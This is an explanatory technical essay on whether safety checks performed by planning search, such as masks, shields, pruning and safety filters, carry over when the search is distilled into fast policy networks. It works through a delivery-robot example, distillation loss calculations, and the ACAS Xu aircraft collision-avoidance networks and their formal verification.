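# Whether safety checks performed by planning search survive distillation into fast policy networks

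## Search, safety checks and the networks trained to copy them

Planning search chooses an action by simulating the consequences of different options with a model and comparing the results. Chess programs work this way, as do the controllers of some robots and vehicles. A planner can also reject an option outright if the simulation ends in a collision or breaks some other stated constraint. Such a test is called a check, whether it runs during the search or after it. Because search is slow, engineers often train a neural network to copy the planner's choices and then let the network act without the planner. This policy network maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions, without simulating anything. Training one system to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, with the slow planner as the teacher and the fast network as the student. The hazards that made the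 checks necessary remain after the planner is removed, so what happens to the checks is a practical question.

A hypothetical delivery robot drives along a city pavement, and several times a second it chooses whether to carry on, slow down, stop, or steer to either side. Before each choice, its planner simulates ten steps ahead, including how people nearby might move, and rejects any action that could end with the robot hitting someone. Beside a parked van, the simulation includes the possibility of a pedestrian stepping out from behind it, so carrying on at full speed fails the check and the robot slows. The manufacturer then records a million of these decisions, trains a network to reproduce them, and ships the robot with only the network. The robot still slows beside parked vans, but it no longer simulates what pedestrians might do.

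### How a tree search reaches a decision

Five possible actions at each of ten steps give 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, sequences, even before counting what the pedestrians might do. Checking them all at every decision is rarely practical, so many planners sample instead. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the method behind the Go program AlphaGo and its successors, grows a tree whose nodes are situations and whose branches are actions, and it mostly explores the branches that look promising.

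*A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) divides each round of the search into four steps. Selection starts at the root, which is the present situation, and moves down the tree to the edge of what the search has explored. Expansion adds a new node there. Evaluation estimates how good the new situation is, either by playing to the end with a simple rule (a rollout) or by using a trained network. Backup uses this estimate to update the running average value of every action on the path back to the root.

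The selection rule has to balance actions that have done well against actions the search has hardly tried. In the common version, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, also use, the search picks the action *a* in state *s* with the highest value of

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

Here *n(s)* is the number of visits to the state, *n(s,a)* is the number of times the search has tried the action there, *r(s,a)* is the sum of the rewards that followed, and *c* sets the weight of exploration. The first term is the average result so far. The second is large for rarely tried actions and shrinks as the search tries them more. After the last round, the planner takes the action with the most visits at the root. In experiments on the board game Hex, Anthony and his co-authors ran 10,000 rounds for each move.

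Later systems rely more on a network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which drops the rollouts and uses a network for all evaluation. The same network gives each move a prior, meaning its probability before any search, and the selection rule adds a bonus proportional to the prior divided by one plus the move's visit count. The search therefore explores moves with high priors early and may spend almost no time on those with tiny priors.

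MCTS covers only the futures it samples, which limits any safety check that relies on simulated collisions. If none of 1,600 simulations (the number AlphaGo Zero used per move in its first training run) includes a child running out from behind the van, the check will miss that danger. The search may therefore check less than its designers suppose, even before a network is trained to copy it.

### Expert iteration, and why the search gets removed

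Anthony, Tian and Barber developed expert iteration, a loop in which a neural network (the student, or "apprentice") learns from a tree search (the teacher, or "expert") and then helps improve it. The apprentice plays games against itself to generate positions, and the expert runs a search from each one. A new apprentice trains on the expert's recommendations. Its probabilities then steer the search towards likely moves, so the next round begins with a stronger expert. They compare this to the distinction psychologists draw between fast intuition and slow reasoning. Studying positions improves a player's first impressions, which makes later study more productive.

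The loop worked well in Hex. A search guided by the apprentice won 97% of its games against the same search without guidance, and the final program beat MoHex 1.0, a former Computer Games Olympiad champion, in 75.3% of games when both ran 10,000 iterations a move. Silver and his colleagues independently developed much the same algorithm for AlphaGo Zero.

A network trained in this way is an example of amortised planning. Most of the computation happens during training, and the learned function then needs little to produce an answer. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the company Conjecture, distinguishes direct optimisers, which assess courses of action and pick the best, from amortised ones, which learn a mapping from inputs to solutions. A version dated 2022 adds that the two seem likely to differ substantially in their safety properties. Many systems combine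 both. AlphaGo Zero and the Hex program kept their search in the finished player, so removing it is a separate design decision.

Search is usually distilled into a network for speed. Anthony and his co-authors estimate that their tree search is orders of magnitude slower than the evaluations made in training the network. AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds for 1,600 simulations, nearly all of which call the network once, whereas the network alone needs a single call. A delay of that length is negligible in Go but significant for a robot on a pavement. Search also uses more memory, because the tree stores counts and values at every node. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) point out in *Policy Gradient Search* that this storage is only useful if the search returns to the same nodes repeatedly, which it cannot do where there are very many possible actions or chance events. A planner also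 needs a model of its environment during deployment. Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023), in *C-MCTS*, assume that an accurate simulator will require too much computation to run at that stage, and plan with a less accurate one.

Removing the search weakens play even when safety is not at issue. The raw AlphaGo Zero network, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055 on the Elo scale of playing strength, while the program with search reached 5,185. A 200-point gap gives the stronger player a 75% chance of winning, and this gap is more than ten times that size. The difference was smaller in Hex, where Anthony and colleagues tested six networks and measured MCTS at 123 to 481 points above the network alone. These figures measure playing strength and don't include a violation rate, the share of decisions or episodes in which a constraint is broken. They do show that a student can train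 on a search's choices at enormous scale and still lack much of what the search contributes.

### Where a check can sit

Planners reject actions at different points, and the point matters because some of those places disappear along with the search.

The simplest check removes forbidden actions before any search begins. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe AlphaZero, which sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the other probabilities. The Hex network has a similar mask over occupied cells. Because such a mask acts on the network's output, it applies with or without a search, and the network never has to learn the rule.

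Checking whether an action is safe often takes more foresight than checking whether a chess move is legal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anything abnormal is visible. Another example in the paper is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Its valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens, and up to two litres a second may flow in while nothing flows out. The shield, a component that withholds or replaces unsafe actions, therefore forbids opening the valve at any level above 93 litres. An algorithm does all the looking ahead beforehand by exactly solving a game of 602 states, so at run time the shield only has to look up which actions it may allow.

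Checks can also prune the tree as it grows. In C-MCTS, Parthasarathy and co-authors train a "safety critic", a group of networks that predict future cost, and use it at the expansion step. If the cost already incurred on the path plus the predicted future cost exceeds the limit, the search does not grow that branch. But if the networks disagree too much, the algorithm ignores their prediction and grows the branch anyway. With a low tolerance for disagreement, the planner ignored most predictions that a branch would exceed the cost limit, and it went over the limit. With a higher tolerance, it stayed within the limit and committed far fewer violations. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) presents a stricter algorithm, which deletes an action when a sampled future breaks the constraint and repairs the statistics above it. Whenever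 the search stops, the tree contains only actions that are safe on the samples so far.

A softer approach penalises danger instead of forbidding it. The planner maximises *r* − λ*c*, the reward minus the cost multiplied by a weight λ. This rules out no action, and a large enough reward can outweigh a given risk. Other planners keep cost separate from reward and require its expected total to stay below a threshold. Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024) note in *Threshold UCT* that a fifty-fifty gamble with a possible cost of *C* adds at least *C*/2 to the expected cost, whichever way it turns out. A robot under such a rule may take a small chance of hitting someone if the average cost stays within the limit. The robot in the example above follows a stricter rule and rejects any action that could lead to a collision in its model.

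A planner may also verify a finished plan. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes one method, which computes every state the system could reach up to some horizon, then confirms that all of them are safe and that the last ones lie in a region where the system can remain safe. The last condition is needed because a robot could complete ten simulated steps without a collision but be moving too fast to avoid one at step eleven. A sound check would therefore require every plan to end safely, for example with the robot at a standstill out of anyone's way.

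The safety filter comes last. It lets the planner or network choose freely, then replaces an unsafe choice before the machine carries it out. The replacement may be a fixed fallback such as braking, or the safe action nearest to the one proposed. Alshiekh and co-authors stress that such a filter works on an already trained policy, which need not account for it. But a filter can hide a bad policy, and they warn that a system trained behind one may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter has to stay. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports that when a filter is added only after training, the learned strategy may conflict with it, and its interventions then reduce performance more. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that a filter that intervenes only at the last moment can make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe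 region.

Masks and filters can therefore keep working after distillation, because they act on a proposed action regardless of its source. Pruning and cost estimates operate on simulated futures, which a policy network does not produce. Plan verification is similarly affected because the student network outputs only an action, so someone would have to supply the rest of the plan before it could be verified. For the effects of these checks to outlast the search, the network has to learn them from its training examples.

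### Four meanings of "survive"

If the robot's manufacturer says the safety check survived distillation, the claim could mean that the network makes the same choices the planner would on streets like those in the training records, or that it also does so on streets unlike any in the records. It could mean that the network still computes internally where people might go and whether the robot would hit them. Or it could mean that whatever the manufacturer could prove about the planner also holds for the network.

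Agreement on familiar streets is the easiest of these to measure, but the measure still has to be chosen carefully. In the Hex experiments, a network trained on 100,000 positions failed to predict the search's preferred move 47.7% of the time. After three more batches of data, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. A network can match the search's results while making many different choices. This hardly matters in a game where several moves may be equally good, but on the pavement it matters very much which choices differ.

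A student network can agree with its teacher on every familiar street without having learned the teacher's safety check. In the training records, hidden pedestrians and parked vans occur together. A network that estimates where an unseen person might be will slow beside a van, but so will one that has only learned to slow beside large box-shaped objects. Training rewards both equally, and a test on similar streets cannot distinguish them. At a tall hedge, only the first would slow down. A network could also slow at the hedge without doing what the planner did, if it had learned a rule such as "slow down wherever the view is blocked". That rule would be good enough for many purposes, but it involves no simulated pedestrian and could fail where a simulation would succeed.

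A safety guarantee has to come from an argument, however well a system behaves in trials. Krasowski and co-authors distinguish between methods that only encourage safety, those with probabilistic guarantees and those with hard guarantees. A hard guarantee rests on a test that may reject a safe action but never passes an unsafe one, and it holds only if the model covers everything relevant that the real system can do. The argument behind the test does not extend to a network trained to copy its outputs. For that network, the manufacturer has a record of trials, which can miss rare failures. With no collision in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence, so 3,000 clean runs are compatible with one collision in every thousand.

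The student also cannot inherit a guarantee that the teacher never had, and a planner that samples its futures or relies on a learned cost estimate may not have had one. But if a proven filter checks the network's actions, and the filter's model of the street is right, the robot will not hit anyone even if the network has learned nothing about pedestrians. It will probably make deliveries poorly, though, because it will keep stopping and starting.

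## What the training target records of a check

For each recorded situation, the student usually learns from a short list of numbers giving the share of the search's visits that went to each action. The training record leaves out the search tree, which contained the simulated pedestrian and the foreseen collision. A rejected action therefore appears in the record only as a zero or a very small number.

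### The distillation loss

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, write out the usual form of this target. If *N(s,a)* is the number of simulations that tried action *a* from situation *s*, the target probability is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/T}}$$

The temperature *T* sets how sharp the target is. At *T* = 1 it equals the plain share of visits, and lower values move probability towards the most visited action. The student outputs its own probabilities *p(a|s)*, and training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy between the two, averaged over all recorded situations:

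$$L(s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log p(a\mid s)$$

With natural logarithms, the unit of this loss is the nat. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the target.

Suppose the delivery robot's planner runs 1,600 simulations beside the parked van. It gives 70% of its visits to slowing down, 20% to stopping and 5% to steering each way. Carrying on at full speed fails the check and gets no visits. A student that matches these proportions exactly has a loss of 0.871 nats. A student that gives full speed a 5% probability, and scales the other four actions down proportionally, has a loss of 0.922 nats. The difference is −log 0.95, or about 0.051.

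Carrying on contributes nothing to this sum, because its log-probability is multiplied by a target of zero. Training lowers its probability only because the probabilities must add up to one, so any probability the student assigns to carrying on is unavailable to the other actions. This pressure is equally strong whether the planner predicted a collision or never tried the action because its prior was tiny.

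### A rare hazard in the average loss

Now suppose that such a hazard arises in one of every 10,000 situations. The student gives the unsafe action 5% there and matches the planner perfectly everywhere else. Its average loss rises by

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times(-\log 0.95)\approx 0.000005\ \text{nats}$$

If a delivery takes 200 decisions, a thousand deliveries contain 200,000 decisions, about 20 of them hazardous. A student that samples actions from its probabilities will choose the unsafe action in 5% of those 20. If every such choice ends in an accident, the robot has about one accident per thousand deliveries, while the planner has none. The true figure could be higher, since the student's earlier mistakes may lead it into hazards more often than the planner encounters them.

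Training can reduce the loss far more by improving ordinary decisions. If the student also misplaces 1% of its probability in ordinary situations, cutting that to 0.99% lowers the loss by about 0.0001 nats, roughly twenty times as much as removing the hazard error. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the hazard error would still disappear, because only an exact match gives the lowest loss. But the manufacturer's million records contain only about a hundred hazardous situations.

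The manufacturer could also have the network take its most probable action instead of sampling. This hides the error until the unsafe action becomes more probable than the best safe one. If the remaining probability is divided in the planner's proportions, that happens when the unsafe action's probability reaches about 41%.

| Probability of the unsafe action in a hazard | Added average loss (nats) | Accidents per 1,000 deliveries, sampling | Accidents per 1,000 deliveries, most probable action |
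|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.000005 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.000022 | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.000051 | 8 | 0 |
| 45% | 0.000060 | 9 | 20 |

As the student's probability for the unsafe action rises from 40% to 45%, the robot goes from no accidents to an accident at every hazard, while the average loss rises by 0.000009 nats. A little further training could cause that change without visibly affecting the loss. The threshold also depends on how the planner divides its visits among the safe actions. If slowing and stopping each received 40% of the visits, the unsafe action would overtake them at 29%. Even after the change, student and planner would choose the same action in 99.99% of situations, so a high agreement rate for a network that replaces aircraft collision-avoidance tables would not by itself rule out this kind of failure.

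### What a hard check does to the search

The calculation assumed a target of exactly zero, but an ordinary search often has to try a dangerous action a few times before it finds the danger. If 8 of the 1,600 simulations went to carrying on, the target for that action would be 0.5%. The planner would still never carry on, because it picks the most visited action. A student that copied the target perfectly and sampled from it would have about one accident in 10,000 deliveries. A temperature of 0.5, which squares the counts, would cut the 0.5% to about 0.005%.

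Constrained tree search can keep unsafe actions out of the visit counts. *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) applies the check before an action joins the tree. A language model turns a written strategy into executable constraints, such as placing five troops on a given territory in the board game Risk, and proposes candidate moves. A program discards the candidates that break the current constraint. If none passes, the search falls back on a second test of the same candidates. With GPT-4.1 as the language model, the method planned troop placements closer to human ones than ordinary tree search did (a distance of 0.51 against 0.76). This distance measures fidelity to a strategy, not safety. A discarded candidate leaves no count or value, so a student trained on the tree's visit counts could not distinguish it from a move that the language model never proposed.

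Other actions prove unsafe only after the search has tried them. Simulations in which the robot drives on into a pedestrian then lower the average value of the earlier step that led there, even if the planner would never drive on in reality. Checking only the final choice doesn't correct this distortion, which then enters the training target through the visit counts of safe actions. The repair step in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* corrects both values and counts. In simulated experiments, the algorithm chose much safer actions than the baseline, even with very few searches of the tree. They also did better on the planner's own objective, an improvement the paper attributes to this correction.

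Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, go on to distil a constrained search, so their results show what a student can keep. Their network outputs action probabilities, an expected return, and the probability of a failure at some later point. During the search, each action has a running estimate of its failure risk, which combines the immediate risk *p* with the network's prediction *p′* of the later risk:

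$$p+\delta(1-p)p'$$

Here δ sets the weight of the prediction. The search selects only actions whose estimated risk is within a limit. A limit that is too strict could rule out every action, so the algorithm raises the limit when an estimate is above it, lowers it when an estimate is below it, and always leaves at least one action available. The test problems were a localisation task, a simulated aircraft collision-avoidance system and underground carbon storage, with target failure rates of 1%, 1% and 5%. The full system failed in 1%, 0% and 5% of runs, while a version trained with a fixed limit failed in 66%, 3% and 69%.

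When every action is risky, the search relaxes its risk limit and picks among the least risky actions. The student is trained to match the resulting action probabilities, which don't show whether the search chose among safe actions or had to relax its limit.

Moss and colleagues also ran the student without any search, taking the action it rated most probable each time. The student failed in 1%, 0% and 6% of runs, almost the same as the full system, so nearly all of the check's measured effect in these problems remained without the search. However, each figure comes from 100 runs, and no failures in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Danger was also common enough that the student was probably trained on many examples of what to avoid. Without a trained network to guide it, the search failed in 32% of the aircraft runs and all of the carbon-storage runs. A hazard that appears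 once in 10,000 situations would be a much harder test.

### What other targets keep

A visit count is one of several training targets a planner could supply. The table compares five of them for the moment beside the van, using invented numbers.

| Training target | What the student receives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | Slow down | How the planner ranked the other actions |
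| Visit counts | Slow down 70%, stop 20%, steer 5% each way, carry on 0% | Why carrying on has 0% |
| Action values | Slow down 7, stop 4, carry on 3 | Whether carrying on scored low because of danger or for another reason |
| Separate cost estimate | Collision risk if the robot carries on: 2% | How the collision would happen |
| Full search record | A pedestrian steps out at step three and the robot hits them at step five | Any danger the search did not sample |

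Action values can keep some information about a rejected action, but only if the planner evaluated the action before rejecting it. They can also combine safety and convenience in a single number. If the planner deducts 100 points for a collision, a 2% collision risk lowers an action's value by two points, the same as a two-point delay penalty. A student trained on these values cannot distinguish the risk from the delay.

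A separate estimate of danger avoids this problem, but using one may still require some planning. ConstrainedZero's failure output rates situations rather than actions, so comparing actions requires simulating at least one step of each. When Moss and colleagues chose actions using only the failure output and a one-step look-ahead, the system failed in 80% of the localisation runs. In carbon storage it never failed, but it earned no return. An estimate of danger can be a useful addition to a policy without being enough to choose actions by itself.

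The fullest target is the search record itself, and Molfetta and colleagues test whether it helps. They trained a search program on each of four board games and had it play against itself with 50 simulations per move. For each position they kept the legal moves, the chosen move, the visit counts, the values and some of the continuations the search had explored. Software then replayed each continuation under the game's rules, dropped any with an illegal move, and turned the rest into a short written explanation. This reasoning trace describes the chosen move, at most one alternative and at most one reply by the opponent. The students were language models, which write text before they answer, so they could learn to write out a comparison of moves as well as the final choice.

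In one condition of the experiment, the student trained directly on the written traces. In another, the student wrote its own answers, and a frozen copy of the same model, given the trace, supplied the token probabilities for the student to match. A control condition used the same procedure but took its moves and explanations from a simple rule-based player that does no search. The researchers then tested the students on 15 new games, counting a move as legal only if it was also in the required format.

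| Student | Before training: wins / legal moves | Direct training on search traces | Rule-based control | Search traces through a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15% / 65% | 20% / 35% | 35% / 70% | 45% / 75% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 45% / 95% | 55% / 95% | 45% / 90% | 55% / 85% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 54% / 100% | 16% / 31% | 56% / 100% | 63% / 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% / 90% | 45% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 50% / 100% |

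Under the teacher procedure, all three Qwen students won more with search traces than with the rule-based control, while Llama showed no difference. This is some evidence that a richer record helps, but the control changes the teacher as well as the record. A student given only the search program's chosen moves, without the alternatives and continuations, would have been a cleaner comparison.

The legality figures are more relevant to safety checks because they show that a student can improve at choosing moves while getting worse at obeying a rule that its teacher never broke. Every move in the traces was legal, and the prompt listed the legal moves. Even so, the share of the student's moves that were legal fell from 95% to 85% in one condition that used a teacher, and from 100% to 31% in one that trained directly on the traces.

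Such traces could pass on a safety check only if the software also chose the alternative differently. It picks the alternative with the most visits, but a search that detects danger early gives the dangerous action few visits or none. In the van example, the trace would show why slowing down is better than stopping and leave out the pedestrian. Traces also wouldn't help with a check that depends on facts missing from the student's input, such as the earlier positions that determine whether a chess position has been repeated.

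### Masks that leave forbidden moves untrained

With a mask like AlphaZero's, a network doesn't have to learn which moves are illegal. What it learns about them depends on whether the training loss uses the probabilities from before or after the mask.

Suppose a network gives three actions raw scores of 5, 3 and 2, and the first action is forbidden. With the mask on, the other two get probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the planner divided its visits in the same proportions, the masked loss is already at its minimum. The loss doesn't penalise the forbidden action's score, so further training leaves it at 5. Without the mask, that action would have a probability of 84%.

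If the loss uses the unmasked probabilities instead, the zeros in the target push down the probabilities of forbidden moves. Almost every position in a board game has illegal moves, so the network gets many more training examples of them than it would of a rare hazard. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches with a learned model instead of the rules of the game, depends on this training. It can mask illegal moves at the root, where the real game supplies the list, but deeper in the tree it has no list and relies on the network having learned to avoid them.

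For the delivery robot, a mask over unsafe actions is harmless as long as it stays in place. But if the manufacturer computes the loss after the mask and later removes the mask to save time, the network may strongly favour the actions the mask used to block, and this would not have shown up in the training loss.

### Training behind a safety filter

A safety filter can have a similar effect on a policy that learns by trial and error. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) studied this effect with a small drone. Their filter is a planner that simulates up to 20 steps ahead, checks whether a safe path exists and, if not, makes the smallest correction that restores one. They used a common type of training algorithm, which stores the action the policy proposed together with the result of the action the filter carried out. In the robot's case, the network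 might propose full speed beside the van, the filter would brake, and the record would show the safe outcome as the result of full speed.

To discourage this, they subtracted a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction from the reward. The task was to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so the policy had a constant incentive to violate the constraints. During training in simulation, policies with the filter violated a constraint in about 0.2% of steps, compared with 83% for policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty.

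The researchers then removed the filter. With a low penalty weight of 0.1, the average score fell from 213 to 11, out of a possible 250. With a weight of 10, it stayed at 211. No version had violated the constraints in testing with the filter on, but every version did without it, including those whose scores had not changed. Heavier penalties reduced the number of violations but did not eliminate them. An unchanged score therefore does not show that a policy remains safe without its filter.

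Agents trained behind a filter do not always come to rely on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents on a pendulum task and two spacecraft-docking tasks, many of them behind a filter, and tested them with the filter on and off. The pendulum agents did equally well either way. In two-dimensional docking, with one type of filter and no penalty for corrections, the success rate fell from 92% to 34% when the filter was off. With a penalty, it fell from 73% to 46%. In three-dimensional docking, agents trained with the penalty succeeded about as often without the filter (92%) as with it (89%). These success rates do not directly measure safety violations, because an agent could also fail by running out of time. Results also varied between agents that differed only in random seed, so testing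 one trained network reveals little about another.

One possible remedy is to store the corrected action instead of the proposed one, so that the network learns from what actually happened. Hamilton and colleagues tested this, and in two-dimensional docking those agents also did worse without the filter. Agents trained with no filter and a penalty for real violations were consistently among the best when tested without a filter. However, they had to commit violations to learn from them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a pavement.

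Some recent designs keep the filter and accept that the policy depends on it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) pairs each robot policy with the same filter in training and in use, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) puts no safety term in the policy's reward and leaves safety to a separately trained filter. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a reward for stability could not replace the filter, and the policy with the filter needed between 1.27 and 1.84 times fewer control steps per episode. In systems like these, the policy is only one part of the controller, and distilling it alone would copy a component that was not designed to be safe without the filter.

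## Aircraft collision avoidance: a planned table compressed into networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, allows an unusually close comparison between a teacher and its student. The teacher is a finite table of planned decisions, and engineers trained small neural networks to replace it. The training data covered every state in the table and included a score for every action, even the rejected ones, which gave these networks much more to learn from than the delivery robot's network had.

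### Planning every decision in advance

ACAS Xu issues turn advisories to keep one aircraft, the ownship, away from another, the intruder. Its designers modelled these encounters as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and the chosen action. Each step earns a reward or a penalty, and the penalties discourage both collisions and disruptive alerts.

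Dynamic programming solves the model by working backwards from the end of an encounter. The score *Q(s,a)* of action *a* in state *s* is the immediate reward *R* plus the average value of the states that could follow, assuming the best action in each:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Suppose a collision scores −1,000 points and a turn scores −5. One second before the aircraft meet, flying straight has a 10% chance of ending in a collision, so its expected score is −100. Turning cuts the chance to 1%, so its expected score is −5 − 10 = −15. The state is therefore worth −15, the better of the two scores, and the calculation for one second earlier can use that number without simulating the ending again.

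Monte Carlo tree search samples some futures for one situation at a time, whereas dynamic programming covers every state and outcome in the model before the aircraft takes off. In flight, the system looks up the scores and picks the advisory with the best one. The table doesn't forbid any advisory outright, so the safety check survives only as low scores for dangerous advisories.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table with seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the ownship's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table scores five possible advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no action, and the other four are weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees a second and strong left and right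 turns at 3 degrees a second. The table stores a score for each advisory in each of 120 million states, which makes 600 million numbers.

ACAS Xu uses the scores of all the advisories, not just the best advisory. Because sensors are imprecise, it averages the scores over several states the aircraft might be in. When there are several intruders, it combines the scores for each intruder.

### Fitting two gigabytes into small networks

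The full table produced by dynamic programming takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers had already made it 180 times smaller by dropping states in regions where the scores vary smoothly, but it still needed over 2 GB. Julian and colleagues wanted a version that would run on existing avionics, because certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive. They estimated that anything under 120 MB would be small enough.

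The researchers first trained one large network of about 600,000 parameters (2.4 MB). With an ordinary squared-error loss, the network estimated the scores accurately but gave the same turn advisory as the table only 72–74% of the time. The best and second-best scores are often so close that a small error reverses their order. They therefore increased the penalty for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating any other's, which raised agreement to 90–94%.

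The large network disagreed with the table in 2.02% of all states, yet in 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise it had 1.27 near mid-air collisions per 10,000, against 1.55 for the table. Julian and colleagues credit the network's smooth output, since the table jumps to the nearest stored state. A disagreement with the table is therefore not necessarily a safety failure.

However, the large network took 50 times as long to run as the table. The researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. The first set of small networks led to 25% more near-collisions than an updated version of the table.

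Part of the trouble came from a rule meant to stop the system from ending an alert too early. After a turn advisory, the table lowers the score of "clear of conflict" if the two aircraft, flying straight on, would pass within 4,000 feet of each other. This is a simple look-ahead check. If *(x, y)* is the intruder's position relative to the ownship and *(u, v)* its relative velocity, the closest approach comes at

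$$t=-\frac{xu+yv}{u^2+v^2}$$

and the distance at that moment follows directly. The penalty has a sharp edge, and a small network with a continuous output reproduced it badly. The attempt also made the scores less accurate elsewhere. Julian and colleagues took the penalty out of the training data and had the system calculate it in flight and apply it to the network's output.

They then addressed a second set of rules, which adjust the scores in flight so that strong alerts do not end too soon. The asymmetric loss had widened the gaps between scores so much that these adjustments often changed nothing. Training on the advisories that the table gives after adjustment reduced the problem. The table below shows the effect of both changes over 10 million simulated encounters. A reversal is a switch from a left turn to a right turn or vice versa.

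| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Probability of a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.47 | 2.70% |
| First 45 networks | 1.85 | 4.75% |
| Closest-approach penalty moved outside the networks | 1.56 | 4.35% |
| Training also matched to in-flight adjustments | 1.45 | 3.14% |

By the final version, the near-collision rate was about the same as the table's. Much of the recovery came from calculating a check explicitly instead of leaving it to the networks.

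### Agreement where the table requires a turn

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the table 92.3–98.5% of the time when its advisory was "clear of conflict", but only 57.4–70.0% of the time when it was a turn.

A single average would hide this. One network scored 97.76% on the clear states and 57.44% on the turns. If 5% of states needed a turn (an illustrative share), its overall agreement would be

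$$0.95\times 97.76\%+0.05\times 57.44\%\approx 95.7\%$$

Out of 1,000 such states, the network would disagree with the table in about 21 of the 950 clear ones and about 21 of the 50 that need a turn. The ordinary cases dominate the average, as in the earlier calculation of the loss from a rare hazard.

But these figures probably overstate what compression lost, because the tables don't appear to be the ones the networks were trained on. Julian and colleagues describe 120 million states across all five previous advisories. Boniol and colleagues describe five tables with about 450 million states in total, and ten vertical-separation times instead of nine. Boniol and colleagues also cite the industry standard of December 2020, while the networks come from a prototype that other researchers were already testing in 2017. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect later changes to the table.

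The paper also doesn't specify whether each network was tested only on the vertical-separation times it was trained for, or whether the comparison applied the closest-approach penalty that Julian and colleagues had moved outside the networks. The percentages also don't distinguish between kinds of disagreement, which could range from a weak left turn in place of a strong one to no turn at all.

In the best like-for-like comparison, the large network kept 90–94% of the turns in the table it was trained on. Julian and colleagues give no equivalent figure for the 45 small networks. The large network's 6–10% error rate on turns is about three to five times the 2.02% they measured over all states. The networks are therefore weaker on turns, although a change of table may have exaggerated this weakness in the 2026 comparison.

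### Proofs about single decisions

Simulations and agreement rates cover only the states someone tests, but a network also accepts any value in between. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a way to check a whole region of inputs at once and tried it on the 45 networks.

Each network has 300 internal units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Fixing which units pass their input on reduces the network to linear equations that standard methods can solve, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks a stated property, and splits the search into a unit's two cases only when it has to. In the tests that finished, the maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks tested for each property, never exceeded 69. If the search ends without finding such an input, the property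 holds, apart from a small risk of rounding errors in the software.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. One requires that a network never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and they proved it for all 42 networks they tested. Other properties took much longer to check. Attempts to prove the first, on distant and slower intruders, took about four and a half days of computing for 41 networks and timed out on four more. The ten properties are still a standard test for verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) divides them into 186 problems and allows 116 seconds for each.

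The eighth property gives direct evidence that compression lost a rule. When vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advisory or give "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input where the network did neither and contradicted the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining. Boniol and colleagues later found that the property holds throughout the relevant table in their version.

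However, the tables do not satisfy every property. The fifth property requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Katz and colleagues proved this for one network, but Boniol and colleagues found that it holds in only three of their five tables and fails when the previous advisory was a right turn. A network that copied those tables exactly would also fail. Whether a disagreement is an error therefore depends on whether the table or the written property is the standard.

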